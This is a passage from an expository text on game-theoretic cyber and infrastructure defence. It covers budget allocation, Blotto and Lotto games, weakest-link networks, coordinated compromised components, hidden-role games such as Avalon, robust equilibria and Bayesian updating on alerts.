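Now suppose the success probability is e^(−x) at the flawed component and half that at the sound one, so a unit of protection reduces it twice as much at the flawed component. An even split gives an average loss of 4.55. Giving the flawed component 0.85 makes both components equally attractive to the attacker and lowers the loss to 4.29. In this case the defender should give the flawed component more protection, even though doing so reveals the flaw.

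Powell's general result is similar. If weaker sites are at least as hard to improve as stronger ones, the defender usually does best to allocate protection the same way whatever the weaknesses are. If weaker sites are easier to improve, protecting them may matter more than keeping the weaknesses secret.

### Colonel Blotto

In the examples above, only the defender has a budget to divide. In a Colonel Blotto game, each side divides its own budget among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. The mathematician Émile Borel described the first such game in 1921, according to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a survey of the field for control engineers.

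Suppose the attacker and the defender each have a budget of 1, choose their allocations at the same time, and the defender wins ties. An attacker who knew the defender's allocation could always win something. If the defender had put less than the full budget on component 1, the attacker could take it by putting everything there. Otherwise, component 2 would be undefended and the attacker could take that. But a defender who knew the attacker's allocation could match it and lose nothing. For any pair of fixed allocations, one side would therefore want to change, so there is no pure equilibrium.

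Mixed equilibria of Colonel Blotto games are difficult to work out. Paarporn and Marden report that Gross and Wagner solved the case of two contests in 1950, and that this remained the state of the art until Brian Roberson's work in 2006. Researchers now often use a simpler version, the General Lotto game, in which each side has to keep to its budget only on average. If the defender's budget is X and the attacker's is Y, the defender keeps a share of the total value equal to

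X/(2Y) if X is less than Y, and 1 − Y/(2X) otherwise.

With equal budgets, the defender keeps half the total value on average, which is 8 out of 16 in the example. The defender does this by drawing component 1's protection uniformly at random between 0 and 1.25, and component 2's between 0 and 0.75. These average 0.625 and 0.375, which add up to the budget of 1. If the attacker spends y on component 1, it wins 10 with probability y/1.25, and if it spends y on component 2, it wins 6 with probability y/0.75. Either way, the attacker gains an average of 8 per unit spent, so it can't gain more by splitting its budget differently.

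Pure equilibria can exist when the two sides value the components differently, and *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) cites research on such cases. In the simplest case, the defender cares only about component 1 and the attacker only about component 2, so each side puts all its resources into the component it cares about.

### When a fixed allocation is good enough

Random protection would be a mistake in the original example. If the defender tosses a coin to decide whether component 1 gets the whole budget or nothing, an attack on it succeeds with an average probability of 68%. A steady allocation of 0.5 uses the same budget on average and lowers the probability to 61%. Because protection has diminishing returns, replacing any random allocation with its average never makes an attack more likely to succeed. In a Blotto contest, by contrast, a small extra amount can turn a certain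 loss into a certain win.

In the zero-sum example, it doesn't matter whether the attacker sees the allocation. If the allocation is hidden, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker chooses a target by coin toss (r = 0.5 in the table), and the defender's best response is again (0.755, 0.245). When the two sides value the targets differently, Bier and colleagues find that the defender prefers to make the allocation public, because it can announce whatever it would have done in secret or use the announcement to steer the attacker towards a less valuable target.

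Other research finds simple solutions when the defender moves first. Powell's *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) shows that its sequential game always has a very simple equilibrium, while many simultaneous games have very complicated mixed equilibria. *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* finds an essentially unique equilibrium when the defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each site.

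Some protection can't be divided. Suppose that instead of a budget, the defender has one guard, who can completely protect one component at a time. If the guard always watches component 1, the attacker takes component 2 and the defender loses 6. If the guard watches component 1 with probability c, the expected losses are 10(1 − c) for an attack on component 1 and 6c for an attack on component 2. Both equal 3.75 when c = 0.625. As with the coin toss between two servers, only the result of the draw has to stay secret. Bier gives the example of air marshals, whose value depends on keeping secret which flights they are on.

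The numbers 0.625 and 0.375 are probabilities that a component is fully covered, not fractions of a guard assigned to it. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker–Defender Attrition Game* (2025) makes this distinction for M identical guards. If any guard can go anywhere, the defender can achieve any set of coverage probabilities that adds up to at most M. Restrictions on where guards can go, such as patrol routes, make some of these combinations impossible.

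### Attacks on several components at once

If protection is again divisible, the attacker hits both components, and the losses add up, the defender minimises 10e^(−x₁) + 6e^(−x₂). The best allocation is still (0.755, 0.245), as with a single attack, but the expected loss doubles to 9.40.

The answer changes if the system needs both components to work. Assuming the two attacks succeed or fail independently, the system survives with probability

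(1 − e^(−x₁))(1 − e^(−x₂))

which is 0.115 for the allocation (0.755, 0.245) and 0.155 for an even split. The even split is the best possible, because losing either component is equally fatal and their separate values of 10 and 6 no longer matter. If either component can keep the system running alone, the system fails only when both attacks succeed. This has probability e^(−x₁) × e^(−x₂) = e^(−1), or 37%, however the defender divides the budget.

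A defender therefore needs to know how losses combine as well as how many attacks to expect. Wang and Shroff (2017) point out in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* that most earlier models either add up the losses or allow an attack on only one target. These assumptions make the games easier to solve but leave out how the components of a network depend on one another.

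Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*, allow several simultaneous attacks but assume that losses add up across targets. The defender has several guards, and the two sides may value the targets differently. With a single attack, the defender can find a good strategy by making the attacker's best target as unattractive as possible. Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, shows why this approach fails with more attacks. If there are two targets, one guard and two attacks, the attacker will hit both targets. The guard should then protect the target where it saves the defender most, even if guarding the other would hurt the attacker more.

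Their algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium starts with no guards, so the attacker hits the most attractive targets. It then adds guard coverage gradually. Whenever one target becomes as attractive as another, it adjusts both sides' probabilities so that neither side can gain by changing strategy. With T targets, it finishes in at most 6T stages. In Korzhyk's tests, games with up to 300 targets took less than a second. A program that listed every way to place 10 guards among 300 targets would take far too long, because there are more than a billion billion.

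These games can have several equilibria, but the defender doesn't need to know which one the attacker expects. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that any of the defender's equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's.

The best strategy is much harder to find when the defender commits first and the attacker can see the coverage probabilities. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) found that in many games with a single attack, the best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so a defender can use it even when unsure whether the attacker is watching. With several attacks, the best commitment may not be an equilibrium strategy, and finding it is NP-hard even if there is only one guard.

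Korzhyk proves this with the knapsack problem, in which a hiker packs the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each item becomes a target. The attacker gives up on a target once its probability of being covered reaches the item's weight, which saves the defender the item's value. The weight limit is the total coverage probability of 1 that one guard can distribute. The defender therefore chooses which targets to make unattractive as the hiker chooses which items to pack.

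### Systems that fail at their weakest link

A system that fails if any one component falls is called a weakest-link system. Paarporn and Marden give a formula for such systems when both sides have budgets and the higher allocation wins, with budgets that have to hold only on average. With n weak points, the defender does exactly as well as in an ordinary General Lotto game against an attacker with n times the budget. The probability that the system stays secure is

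X/(2nY) if X is less than nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise.

When the defender and attacker have equal budgets, a system with two weak points stays secure 25% of the time, and one with ten stays secure 5% of the time. To reach 90%, the defender needs 10 times the attacker's budget with two weak points and 50 times with ten. Removing a weak point may therefore help more than slightly strengthening all of them.

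In equilibrium, the defender draws one random amount of protection and gives it to every weak point, while the attacker picks one weak point at random and concentrates on it. Additional attacks are pointless when protection is equal, because one successful attack brings the system down, and a weaker attack can't succeed if the strongest one fails.

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, prove a similar result for players who pay for what they use instead of having fixed budgets. They also allow for groups of backup components, where the attacker has to defeat every member. Let the system be worth v_D to the defender and let a successful attack be worth v_A to the attacker. The defender's relative strength is

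α = v_D / (v_A · E)

where E measures how exposed the system is. Each component whose loss alone would bring down the system adds 1 to E, and each group of m backups adds 1/m.

Suppose the system is worth 16 to the defender and a successful attack is worth 5 to the attacker. With two critical components, E is 2 and α is 1.6. When α is at least 1, the attacker stays away with probability 1 − 1/α, or 37.5%. If the defender replaces one of the components with a pair of backups, E falls to 1.5 and the attacker stays away 53% of the time. With four critical components and no backups, α is only 0.8. The attacker then always attacks, and the defender leaves the whole system unprotected with probability 1 − α, or 20%, because protecting only some of the components wouldn't stop an attacker who needs just one.

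In every equilibrium of this game, the attacker strikes at most one critical component or one group of backups. Kovenock and Roberson (2015) describe the same pattern in networks, where the attacker strikes one randomly chosen set of nodes just large enough to disconnect the network. In the seven-node network, N2 and N3 form such a set because removing them cuts every route from N1 to N5.

A single strike is the best attack only if the larger allocation is certain to win. Kovenock and Roberson note that Clark and Konrad concluded in 2007 that the attacker should hit every target in contests with a large element of luck. In the two-component example, which also involves luck, a second attack cuts an evenly protected system's chance of survival from 39% to 15.5%. Software flaws may be closer to the case without luck, because an exploit that works on one unpatched server will usually work on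 another. Stolen passwords and deceptive emails involve more chance, so a defender should expect many attempts at once.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta tested both versions in a laboratory experiment, *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*. When the higher allocation always won, participants playing the attacker attacked a single random target more than 80% of the time, as the theory predicted. When luck also affected who won, the theory predicted they would attack every target, but they did so less than 30% of the time and attacked only one almost 45% of the time. A defence designed for a perfectly rational attacker may therefore prepare for more simultaneous attacks than occur.

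*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (August 2026) models a weakest-link system that faces several kinds of attack. The attacker has a separate resource for each kind, while one defensive resource may work against several, better against some than others. Earlier models paired each defence with one attack. In this one, the defender must decide which attacks each resource should counter as well as how much of it to use.

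*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) models an attacker who must get past a series of barriers, can switch between them after failed attempts, and gains more by reaching the goal sooner. The defender sets the strength of each barrier, but very strict settings burden legitimate users. The defender therefore looks for settings that limit what the best possible attacker can achieve. The paper finds that assuming an attacker follows a simple rule of thumb can greatly increase the defender's losses, because a real attacker may leave a difficult barrier and try another.

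### Computing a defence against many attacker types

In a Bayesian leader-follower game, the defender commits to a strategy, and an attacker whose type is hidden responds. The standard way to solve the game is to consider each possible combination of responses by the attacker types. For each combination, a linear program finds the defender's best strategy among those that would lead the types to respond that way. The defender then uses the best of these strategies.

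The guard example is small enough to solve this way by hand. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the attacker shares the defender's values of 10 and 6 (type A), and a 75% chance that the attacker values the components at 2 and 6 (type B). As before, the guard watches component 1 with probability c and otherwise watches component 2. Type A attacks component 1 if c is below 0.625, and type B does so if c is below 0.25. There are four possible guesses:

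| Type A attacks | Type B attacks | Correct when c is | Best c | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | at most 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 2 | between 0.25 and 0.625 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | at least 0.625 | 0.625 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 1 | never | | |

The defender's best strategy is to watch component 1 for 25% of the time, which gives an expected loss of 3. A defender who prepared only for type A would watch it for 62.5% of the time and have an expected loss of 3.75.

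At exactly c = 0.25, type B is indifferent between the components. The first two rows show an expected loss of 7.5 if it attacks component 1 and 3 if it attacks component 2. The figure of 3 relies on the strong version's optimistic assumption about ties. A cautious defender would set c slightly above 0.25, which makes type B prefer to attack component 2 and adds almost nothing to the expected loss of 3.

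A guess has to include one response for every type. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) calls this set of responses an action profile. With n targets and K types, there are nᴷ profiles. With five targets, going from one type to ten raises the number of profiles from five to almost 10 million, and each profile has its own linear program.

No fast method for finding the best commitment is likely to work in all cases. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-hard when there are several types, though not when there is only one. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) proves that it is NP-hard even to guarantee the defender a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff, or a fraction that shrinks almost in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of types.

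The problem is even harder with several attackers, each with a separate hidden type. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) points out that n attackers with K possible types each have Kⁿ combinations of types. It also notes that computing time must grow exponentially with the number of actions available to the defender.

But when the defender has few actions, most of the guesses are impossible and a program can skip them. In the guard example, the defender's strategy is a single number, c, and each type switches targets at one value of c. Ten types divide the possible values of c into at most 11 intervals, so the program has to solve at most 11 cases instead of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This advantage disappears as the number of components grows, because the defender has many probabilities to choose.

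Faster methods exist for games with one attacker type. They calculate the probability that each target is guarded instead of listing every placement of the guards. *Catcher-Evader Games* (Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk) reports that many of these methods don't carry over to games with several types. It proves that the best commitment is NP-hard to compute in its more general class of games, but gives an algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium that performs well in experiments. A defender facing many possible attacker types may therefore have to compute a Nash equilibrium and give up the advantage of committing first. The defender can also merge types that would choose the same targets, which shortens the calculation but makes the defence less precise.

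## What changes when compromised components act together?

The test for a Nash equilibrium considers one deviation at a time, so it can miss an attack that pays only if two components take part. Suppose an attacker controls two components, each of which can stay quiet or act. The attacker earns 2 if both stay quiet, perhaps by copying data that passes through them. If only one acts, the defender notices and the attacker earns 1. If both act, the attacker earns 10. Let each component's payoff be whatever the attacker earns:

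| | Second stays quiet | Second acts |
|---|---|---|
| First stays quiet | 2 | 1 |
| First acts | 1 | 10 |

"Both quiet" is a pure equilibrium, because a component that acted alone would lower the payoff from 2 to 1. "Both act" is also an equilibrium, but a solver that stops at the first one it finds may return the quiet one. A defender who plans on that result expects to lose 2. If a precaution cost 3 and cut the damage from a joint attack to 2, this defender would decline it as a waste of money, and would lose 10 instead of 5 if both components acted.

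The water tank has the same problem. In one of the typical attacks Zhang and colleagues list, the attacker takes over the controller that runs both the valve and the pump. When the water is low, the attacker does the most harm by turning the valve on and closing the pump, which floods the tank for a utility of −30. But "valve off, pump open", which leaves the pump idling for −15, is also an equilibrium between two compromised components. Changing only the valve would make the tank run normally, and changing only the pump would raise utility to 0. Zhang and colleagues have each compromised component maximise its own payoff independently, so the equilibrium test doesn't rule out the milder attack.

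A modeller can represent coordinated attacks by making the attacker a single player who chooses the actions of all the compromised components. That player compares all four combinations of valve and pump actions and picks the one that causes the flood. The information sets also have to change, because an attacker who controls both components knows that both are compromised, whereas a compromised pump modelled as a separate player may not know whether the valve is too.

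### When one exploit takes several components

How much a joint attack matters depends on how often several components are compromised at the same time. Consider a service that runs on three replicas, or identical copies, and accepts the answer that at least two of them give. It fails when two or more are compromised. Each replica is compromised with probability 0.1, but that leaves open how the compromises go together:

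| Replicas compromised | Independent attacks | One exploit takes all three | Each exploit takes two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.243 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Service fails | 0.028 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

The last column might describe replicas that run three different programs, where each pair of programs shares a flaw and the attacker has a 5% chance of exploiting each pair. This is the worst case for an average of 0.3 compromised replicas, because each failure needs at least two, so the probability of failure can't exceed 0.3/2 = 0.15. With the same average, the probability of failure could also be zero, if no two replicas were ever compromised together.

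A joint prior over types can represent any of these cases because it gives a probability to each of the eight combinations of healthy and compromised replicas. For the single exploit, it gives 0.9 to "all healthy", 0.1 to "all compromised" and zero to the other six. A list of each replica's separate probability of compromise is 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 in every case, so it can't distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues' library of stored solutions uses such a list to look up plans, so it would return the same plan for all three columns.

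However, the best plan may differ. Suppose a correct answer from the service is worth 1, a false one is worth −20, and shutting the service down is worth 0. With independent attacks, running the service is worth 0.972 − 20 × 0.028 ≈ 0.41 on average, so the operator should keep it on. With the single exploit, running it is worth 0.9 − 20 × 0.1 = −1.1, so the operator should shut it down.

Adding replicas also helps much less when attacks are correlated. With five replicas, the service fails only if at least three are compromised. The probability of that is 0.9% if the attacks are independent, but still 10% if one exploit compromises every replica.

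Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, design a replicated service that works correctly as long as no more than f nodes are compromised or crashed. It needs at least 2f + 1 nodes, plus one for each node that may be undergoing recovery. They assume that compromises are independent because the nodes are in different places and run different software. But they describe diverse software as reducing correlation, which may leave some. Suppose a service with three replicas tolerates one compromise, and each replica has a 10% chance of being compromised. If attacks are independent, the service fails with probability 2.8%. If a shared flaw compromises all three replicas with probability 5%, and separate attacks make up the rest of each replica's 10%, the probability of failure roughly doubles to 5.8%.

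A full joint prior for eight suspect components needs 255 separate numbers, which nobody is likely to estimate well. It is easier to list the shared causes, such as a common operating system or password, and let Nature draw those first. The game tree then needs one extra move for each shared cause, before the usual move for each component.

### Twenty-eight pairs in a water plant

Zhang and colleagues tested joint attacks on the Secure Water Treatment testbed by solving the game for all 28 pairs of its eight components. They published detailed results for three pairs. Compromising valve MV302 had no effect on system utility, which stayed at 40, so the losses below are measured from 40:

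| Certainly compromised | System utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| MV302 | 40.00 | 0 |
| MV101 | 36.17 | 3.83 |
| P402 | 35.00 | 5.00 |
| P501 | 35.00 | 5.00 |
| MV302 and P402 | 35.00 | 5.00 |
| P402 and P501 | 35.00 | 5.00 |
| MV101 and P402 | 31.17 | 8.83 |

Compromising MV101 and P402 together causes exactly the sum of their separate losses, but an attacker who already controls either P402 or P501 gains nothing from the other.

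Zhang and colleagues recommend stricter protection for components such as P402 and MV101, and less attention to MV302. P402 and P501 would tie for first in a ranking by individual loss, but the benefit of protecting P402 depends on what else the attacker holds. If the attacker also holds MV101, securing P402 raises utility from 31.17 to 36.17. If the attacker also holds P501, securing P402 does not raise utility. A defender with a limited budget who must choose which components to protect before an attack therefore needs to know the losses from combinations of compromised components.

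Ranking components by individual loss can also understate risk, because two components may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. The ranking would put both at the bottom. Testing pairs would reveal this, but it would miss an attack that needs three components. Eight components form 56 sets of three and 255 non-empty sets in all. At 99 seconds per game, solving all 255 would take about seven hours, which is practical for a plant of this size.

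The pair results also depend on the assumption that each compromised component maximises its own payoff. The solver may therefore have returned an equilibrium in which P402 and P501 fail to coordinate, and the utility of 35 would then be too optimistic. Solving the game again with one attacker controlling both pumps would show whether it is.

### Hidden-role games

In the party game Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and know one another, while the other players have to work out whom to trust. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of such games and applies it to cases including networks with compromised nodes and AI debate, in which a judge has to decide which of two AI agents to trust.

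A hidden-role game begins with a random draw that divides the players into two teams, one healthy and one compromised. Everyone on a team has the same payoff, and one team's gain is the other's loss. The compromised players know who is on which team, but the healthy ones generally don't. The draw can follow any joint distribution, so compromises can be correlated.

For these games, Carminati and colleagues look for the joint strategy that gives the healthy team its best expected result against a compromised team that knows the strategy and responds as harmfully as it can. They reject Nash equilibrium because it doesn't capture teamwork. Even a fully healthy team can be stuck at a poor equilibrium, such as "off and closed" in the water tank. They also reject solutions in which each team agrees on secret random choices before play, because the players don't yet have teams at that point.

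To calculate this, they split each player into a good self and a bad self. The good self acts if the draw makes the player healthy; otherwise the bad self acts. Other players see what Server3 does and which messages it sends, but not which self is acting. This is similar to Selten's approach, which uses a separate player for each type. The model no longer has hidden roles, because every good self is on one team and every bad self is on the other.

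With five components, this gives ten players. Carminati and colleagues also define a version with six players, in which one adversary replaces the five bad selves, sees everything they see and chooses all their actions. They recommend the ten-player version for most party games, where the conspirators are separate people, and the six-player version for network security, where one attacker controls all the corrupted nodes. The difference matters when players can send private messages. Healthy players could confuse two human conspirators by telling them different things, but an attacker who controls both nodes can compare the messages.

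### Who commits first

The order in which the two sides commit to their strategies nearly always matters in a hidden-role game with private communication, unlike in an ordinary two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies. If the compromised team had to commit first, the healthy players could then agree on a long random password and all announce it at the same moment. The compromised players couldn't know the password because their strategy was already fixed, so the announcement would expose them and turn the game into one with public roles.

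Carminati and colleagues therefore make the healthy team commit first. This order also matches real intrusions, because an attacker who takes over a server can usually read its software, including any password that a healthy copy would send. A defence should work even if compromised components can imitate healthy ones perfectly.

A small game shows how much private messages can help under this rule. One of five players, chosen at random, is secretly an adversary. All five choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the healthy team wins only if all five choices match. If the players can't communicate, the healthy team wins 1/16 of the time. Public messages don't help, because the adversary hears them and can pick the bit the others are less likely to choose.

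With private messages, the healthy team can win 1/6 of the time. Imagine a trusted mediator who picks at random from the 12 strings of five bits in which at most one bit differs from the rest, and privately sends each player one bit. An adversary who receives a 0 knows that there are six equally likely strings:

- In one, everyone has a 0, so the team wins if the adversary plays 0.
- In one, the other four players have a 1, so the team wins if the adversary plays 1.
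- In four, the other players' bits already differ from one another, so the team loses whatever the adversary does.

Whichever bit the adversary plays, the team wins in exactly one of the six cases.

### When the game can be solved quickly

The mediator is also the basis of the main result in *Hidden-Role Games*. Carminati and colleagues prove that a program can calculate the value of the game in polynomial time under the following conditions:

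- the number of players is constant;
- players can send private messages;
- a single adversary coordinates the compromised players;
- the compromised players are a strict minority, meaning fewer than half.

The proof first adds a mediator who is certain to be healthy. The healthy team loses nothing if all its members report honestly to the mediator and follow its recommendations. The mediator also sends recommendations to compromised players, since it can't identify them. Compromised players may lie, but only with reports a healthy player could plausibly send, because any other message would expose them. This leaves a two-player zero-sum game between the mediator and the attacker, which standard methods can solve.

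The next step removes the mediator. Secure multiparty computation is a set of cryptographic methods that let a group compute a result together without revealing their private inputs to one another. If more than half the players are honest, the players can use it to do the mediator's calculations themselves, with a tiny probability of error. A plant with a trusted central controller can skip this step and use the controller as the mediator.

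"Polynomial" here means that computing time grows polynomially with the size of the game tree when the number of players is fixed. Adding components can still greatly increase computing time. If the original tree has H nodes and up to c players are compromised, the two-player game can have up to H^(c+1) nodes. A tree of 1,000 nodes with two compromised players could therefore produce a game with a billion nodes.

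Without these conditions, the problem is usually hard even for a fixed number of players:

| Compromised team | No messages | Public messages only | Private messages too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated minority | NP-complete | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Coordinated, any size | NP-complete | NP-hard | Open |
| Uncoordinated | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-hard | coNP-hard |

coNP-hard problems are about as difficult as NP-hard ones, and researchers believe Σ₂ᴾ-hard problems are harder still. Coordination makes the attacker more dangerous, but it also makes the game easier to solve, because a program can treat the attacker as one player instead of working out how several players with different information would cooperate. The minority condition is restrictive for systems with shared flaws, because if one exploit compromises all three replicas, no healthy majority remains to replace the mediator.

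### The cost of not knowing who is compromised

Carminati and colleagues also measure how much the healthy team loses when roles are hidden. They consider games that the team would be certain to win if everyone's role were public. In the worst such game, hiding the roles lowers the team's chance of winning from 1 to p, the probability of the most likely set of compromised players.

The healthy team can always assume that the most likely set of compromised players is the true one and play accordingly, which succeeds with probability at least p. In some games it can do no better than this guess, for example when every healthy player has to name the true set exactly.

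Correlation between compromises weakens redundancy, but it can also make the compromised components easier to guess. When two of eight components are compromised and all 28 pairs are equally likely, not knowing which pair it is can reduce the defender's chance of winning by a factor of up to 28. If a shared flaw gives one pair a probability of one half, the factor is at most 2.

To test their method, Carminati and colleagues solved versions of the board game Avalon for five and six players. Two players are secretly attackers. The group repeatedly votes on whom to send on a mission, and an attacker who goes can sabotage it. The healthy team needs three successful missions. In some versions, a healthy player called Merlin knows who the attackers are, but the attackers can still win at the end by identifying Merlin. Merlin can't see an attacker who has the role of Mordred. Another healthy player,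 Percival, knows that two people are Merlin and an attacker called Morgana, but not which is which. With best play, the healthy team wins with these probabilities:

| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin and one Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 55.8% | Too large to solve |

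When no player has a special role, hiding which players are attackers cuts the five-player team's chance of winning by a factor of 3.3, well below the worst-case factor of 10. Adding Merlin, a player who knows both attackers, more than doubles the team's chance, even though Merlin has to stay hidden. Most of that advantage disappears if Merlin can identify only one of them.

Five-player Avalon has at least 10⁵⁶ information sets. Carminati and colleagues reduced the largest version they solved to 26 million endpoints. They found an approximate solution in under ten minutes, but exact solutions took hours or tens of hours. Much of the reduction came from features of Avalon that a treatment plant may not share. For example, the healthy majority can control every vote, so the program can ignore the attackers' votes.

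### Guarantees that need no prior

Hidden-role games still need a probability for each possible set of compromised players. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines equilibria that instead use a limit on how many players may misbehave.

An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can change strategy together in a way that benefits any of its members. For a coalition C, this means

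uᵢ(σ_C, σ₋C) ≥ uᵢ(τ_C, σ₋C)

for every member i and every alternative joint strategy τ_C, where σ is the equilibrium and −C stands for everyone outside the coalition. A 1-resilient equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. "Both quiet" in the opening example is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient, because the two components can raise their payoff from 2 to 10 together. Abraham and colleagues rule out deviations that benefit even one member because one player may control the whole coalition, for instance after hijacking several nodes in a network.

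Coalition members can also share what they know. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) describes a player who can pass, for a payoff of 1, or guess another player's hidden bit, for 5 if right and −5 if wrong. A blind guess is worth 0 on average, so the player passes. If the other player reveals the bit, guessing is worth 5. The paper's definition therefore lets coalition members talk privately before they act. Similarly, a compromised sensor could tell a compromised valve the true water level.

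Resilience protects against players who want to gain, but not against players who only want to do damage. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives the example of a group negotiating a deal. Everyone gets 2 if all stay. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition gains by leaving, so "everyone stays" is k-resilient for every k. But if a single player leaves anyway, the others get 0 instead of 2.

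Abraham and colleagues therefore add a second condition. A set of strategies is t-immune if no group of up to t players can make anyone outside the group worse off. A (k, t)-robust equilibrium combines the two conditions, so coalitions of up to k players have no reason to deviate even when up to t other players behave arbitrarily. *Gamu Blue* (2024) presents a software tool for security equilibria and gives the same definitions.

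For a defender, t-immunity is a guarantee that holds for every set of up to t compromised components. It doesn't depend on how likely each component is to be compromised, whether the compromises are correlated, or what the attacker wants. The three replicas with majority voting have this property for t = 1, since one compromised replica can't change the accepted answer.

Immunity guarantees only that healthy components will do no worse than in the equilibrium, and the equilibrium itself may be poor. In the tank game where an attacker can only close the pump, keeping the valve off is immune but gives a utility of 0. If the pump has a 1% chance of being compromised, turning the valve on when the water is low gives a utility of 29.4, so a defender who trusts that estimate would lose a lot of utility by choosing the immune strategy.

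In many games no robust equilibrium exists at all. Halpern points out that nothing guarantees one except in the ordinary Nash case of k = 1 and t = 0. A trusted mediator can make one possible, and the players can sometimes replace the mediator by exchanging messages. Abraham and colleagues establish how many players this takes in general. The last column gives the smallest number for k = 1 and t = 1:

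| What the players have | Condition on n | Smallest n |
|---|---|---|
| Private channels only | n > 3k + 3t | 7 |
| Known payoffs and a way to punish deviators | n > 2k + 3t | 6 |
| A broadcast channel, if a small error is acceptable | n > 2k + 2t | 5 |
| Cryptography, if a small error is acceptable | n > k + 3t | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys, if a small error is acceptable | n > k + t | 3 |

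To see where the 7 comes from, suppose a secret key is split among seven components so that any three shares reveal it. One selfish and one malicious component together hold only two shares, so they can't learn the key. If both send false shares, the five correct ones are enough to identify the errors and recover the key. With six components, only four correct shares would remain, which isn't always enough.

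If one organisation owns all the components, the healthy ones share a goal and the main concern is t. The limit k matters when different companies own the nodes, as in internet routing, and some of those companies might cooperate for profit.

Choosing t still requires probabilities. Immunity for t = 1 protects the three replicas until a second one is compromised. The probability of that is 2.8% if the attacks are independent and 10% if one exploit compromises all three, so the defender needs a joint prior to estimate how often the guarantee will lapse.

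## What changes when defender and attacker keep adapting?

In the component games for the news website and the treatment plant, each component acts only once, so a compromised component can't wait before attacking. A real intruder can behave normally for months while learning how the system works. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) cites a report that US companies took an average of 197 days to detect a data breach in 2018 and 69 days to contain it. The defender can use that time too, because alerts and logs accumulate. Modeling this requires a game with several stages, in which beliefs change from one stage to the next.

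The usual solution for such games is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It specifies a strategy and a belief for each player at every stage, and it has to meet two conditions:

- At every stage, each player's strategy for the rest of the game is a best response, given the player's current belief and the other players' strategies.
- Each player updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the prior, the other players' strategies and what it has observed.

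Bayes' rule gives no answer after an event that had zero probability. If no server ever requests administrator rights in equilibrium and one does so anyway, the rule would divide zero by zero. Huang and Zhu's 2018 definition allows any belief in that case. The defender could decide that the server is certainly compromised or certainly healthy, and the two beliefs may support different equilibria. This problem disappears if healthy components also cause occasional alerts, because then no observation has zero probability.

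### Updating on alerts

Let b be the probability that a server is compromised. In each period, the server sets off an alert with probability c if it is compromised and h if it is healthy. After an alert, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′ = bc / [bc + (1 − b)h]

If the prior probability that a server is compromised is 0.2, and in each period a compromised server sets off an alert with probability c = 0.6 and a healthy one with probability h = 0.1, the defender can update after each period. The probability that the server is compromised and sets off an alert is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the probability that it is healthy and sets off an alert is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. One alert therefore raises the defender's belief that the server is compromised to 0.12/0.20 = 0.6, and a second raises it to 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. If the first period instead passes without an alert, the same rule applies with 1 − c and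 1 − h, and the belief falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

These figures are correct only if each period's alert is independent evidence. If one misconfigured program sets off the same alert twice, the second alert adds almost no information, and a defender who gives it full weight will be too suspicious.

The rate of 0.6 also depends on what the attacker does. An attacker who imitates a healthy server lowers it to 0.1, and alerts then carry no information:

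| Observation | Belief if the attacker acts openly | Belief if the attacker imitates a healthy server |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One alert | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Two alerts | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| One quiet period | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Three quiet periods | 0.02 | 0.2 |

In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the defender knows the attacker's strategy and uses the correct column. A real defender may have measured the 0.6 in past attacks and may keep using it against an attacker who has since become more careful. Three quiet periods would then lower the defender's belief that the server is compromised to 0.02, although the probability is still 0.2.

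### When waiting pays

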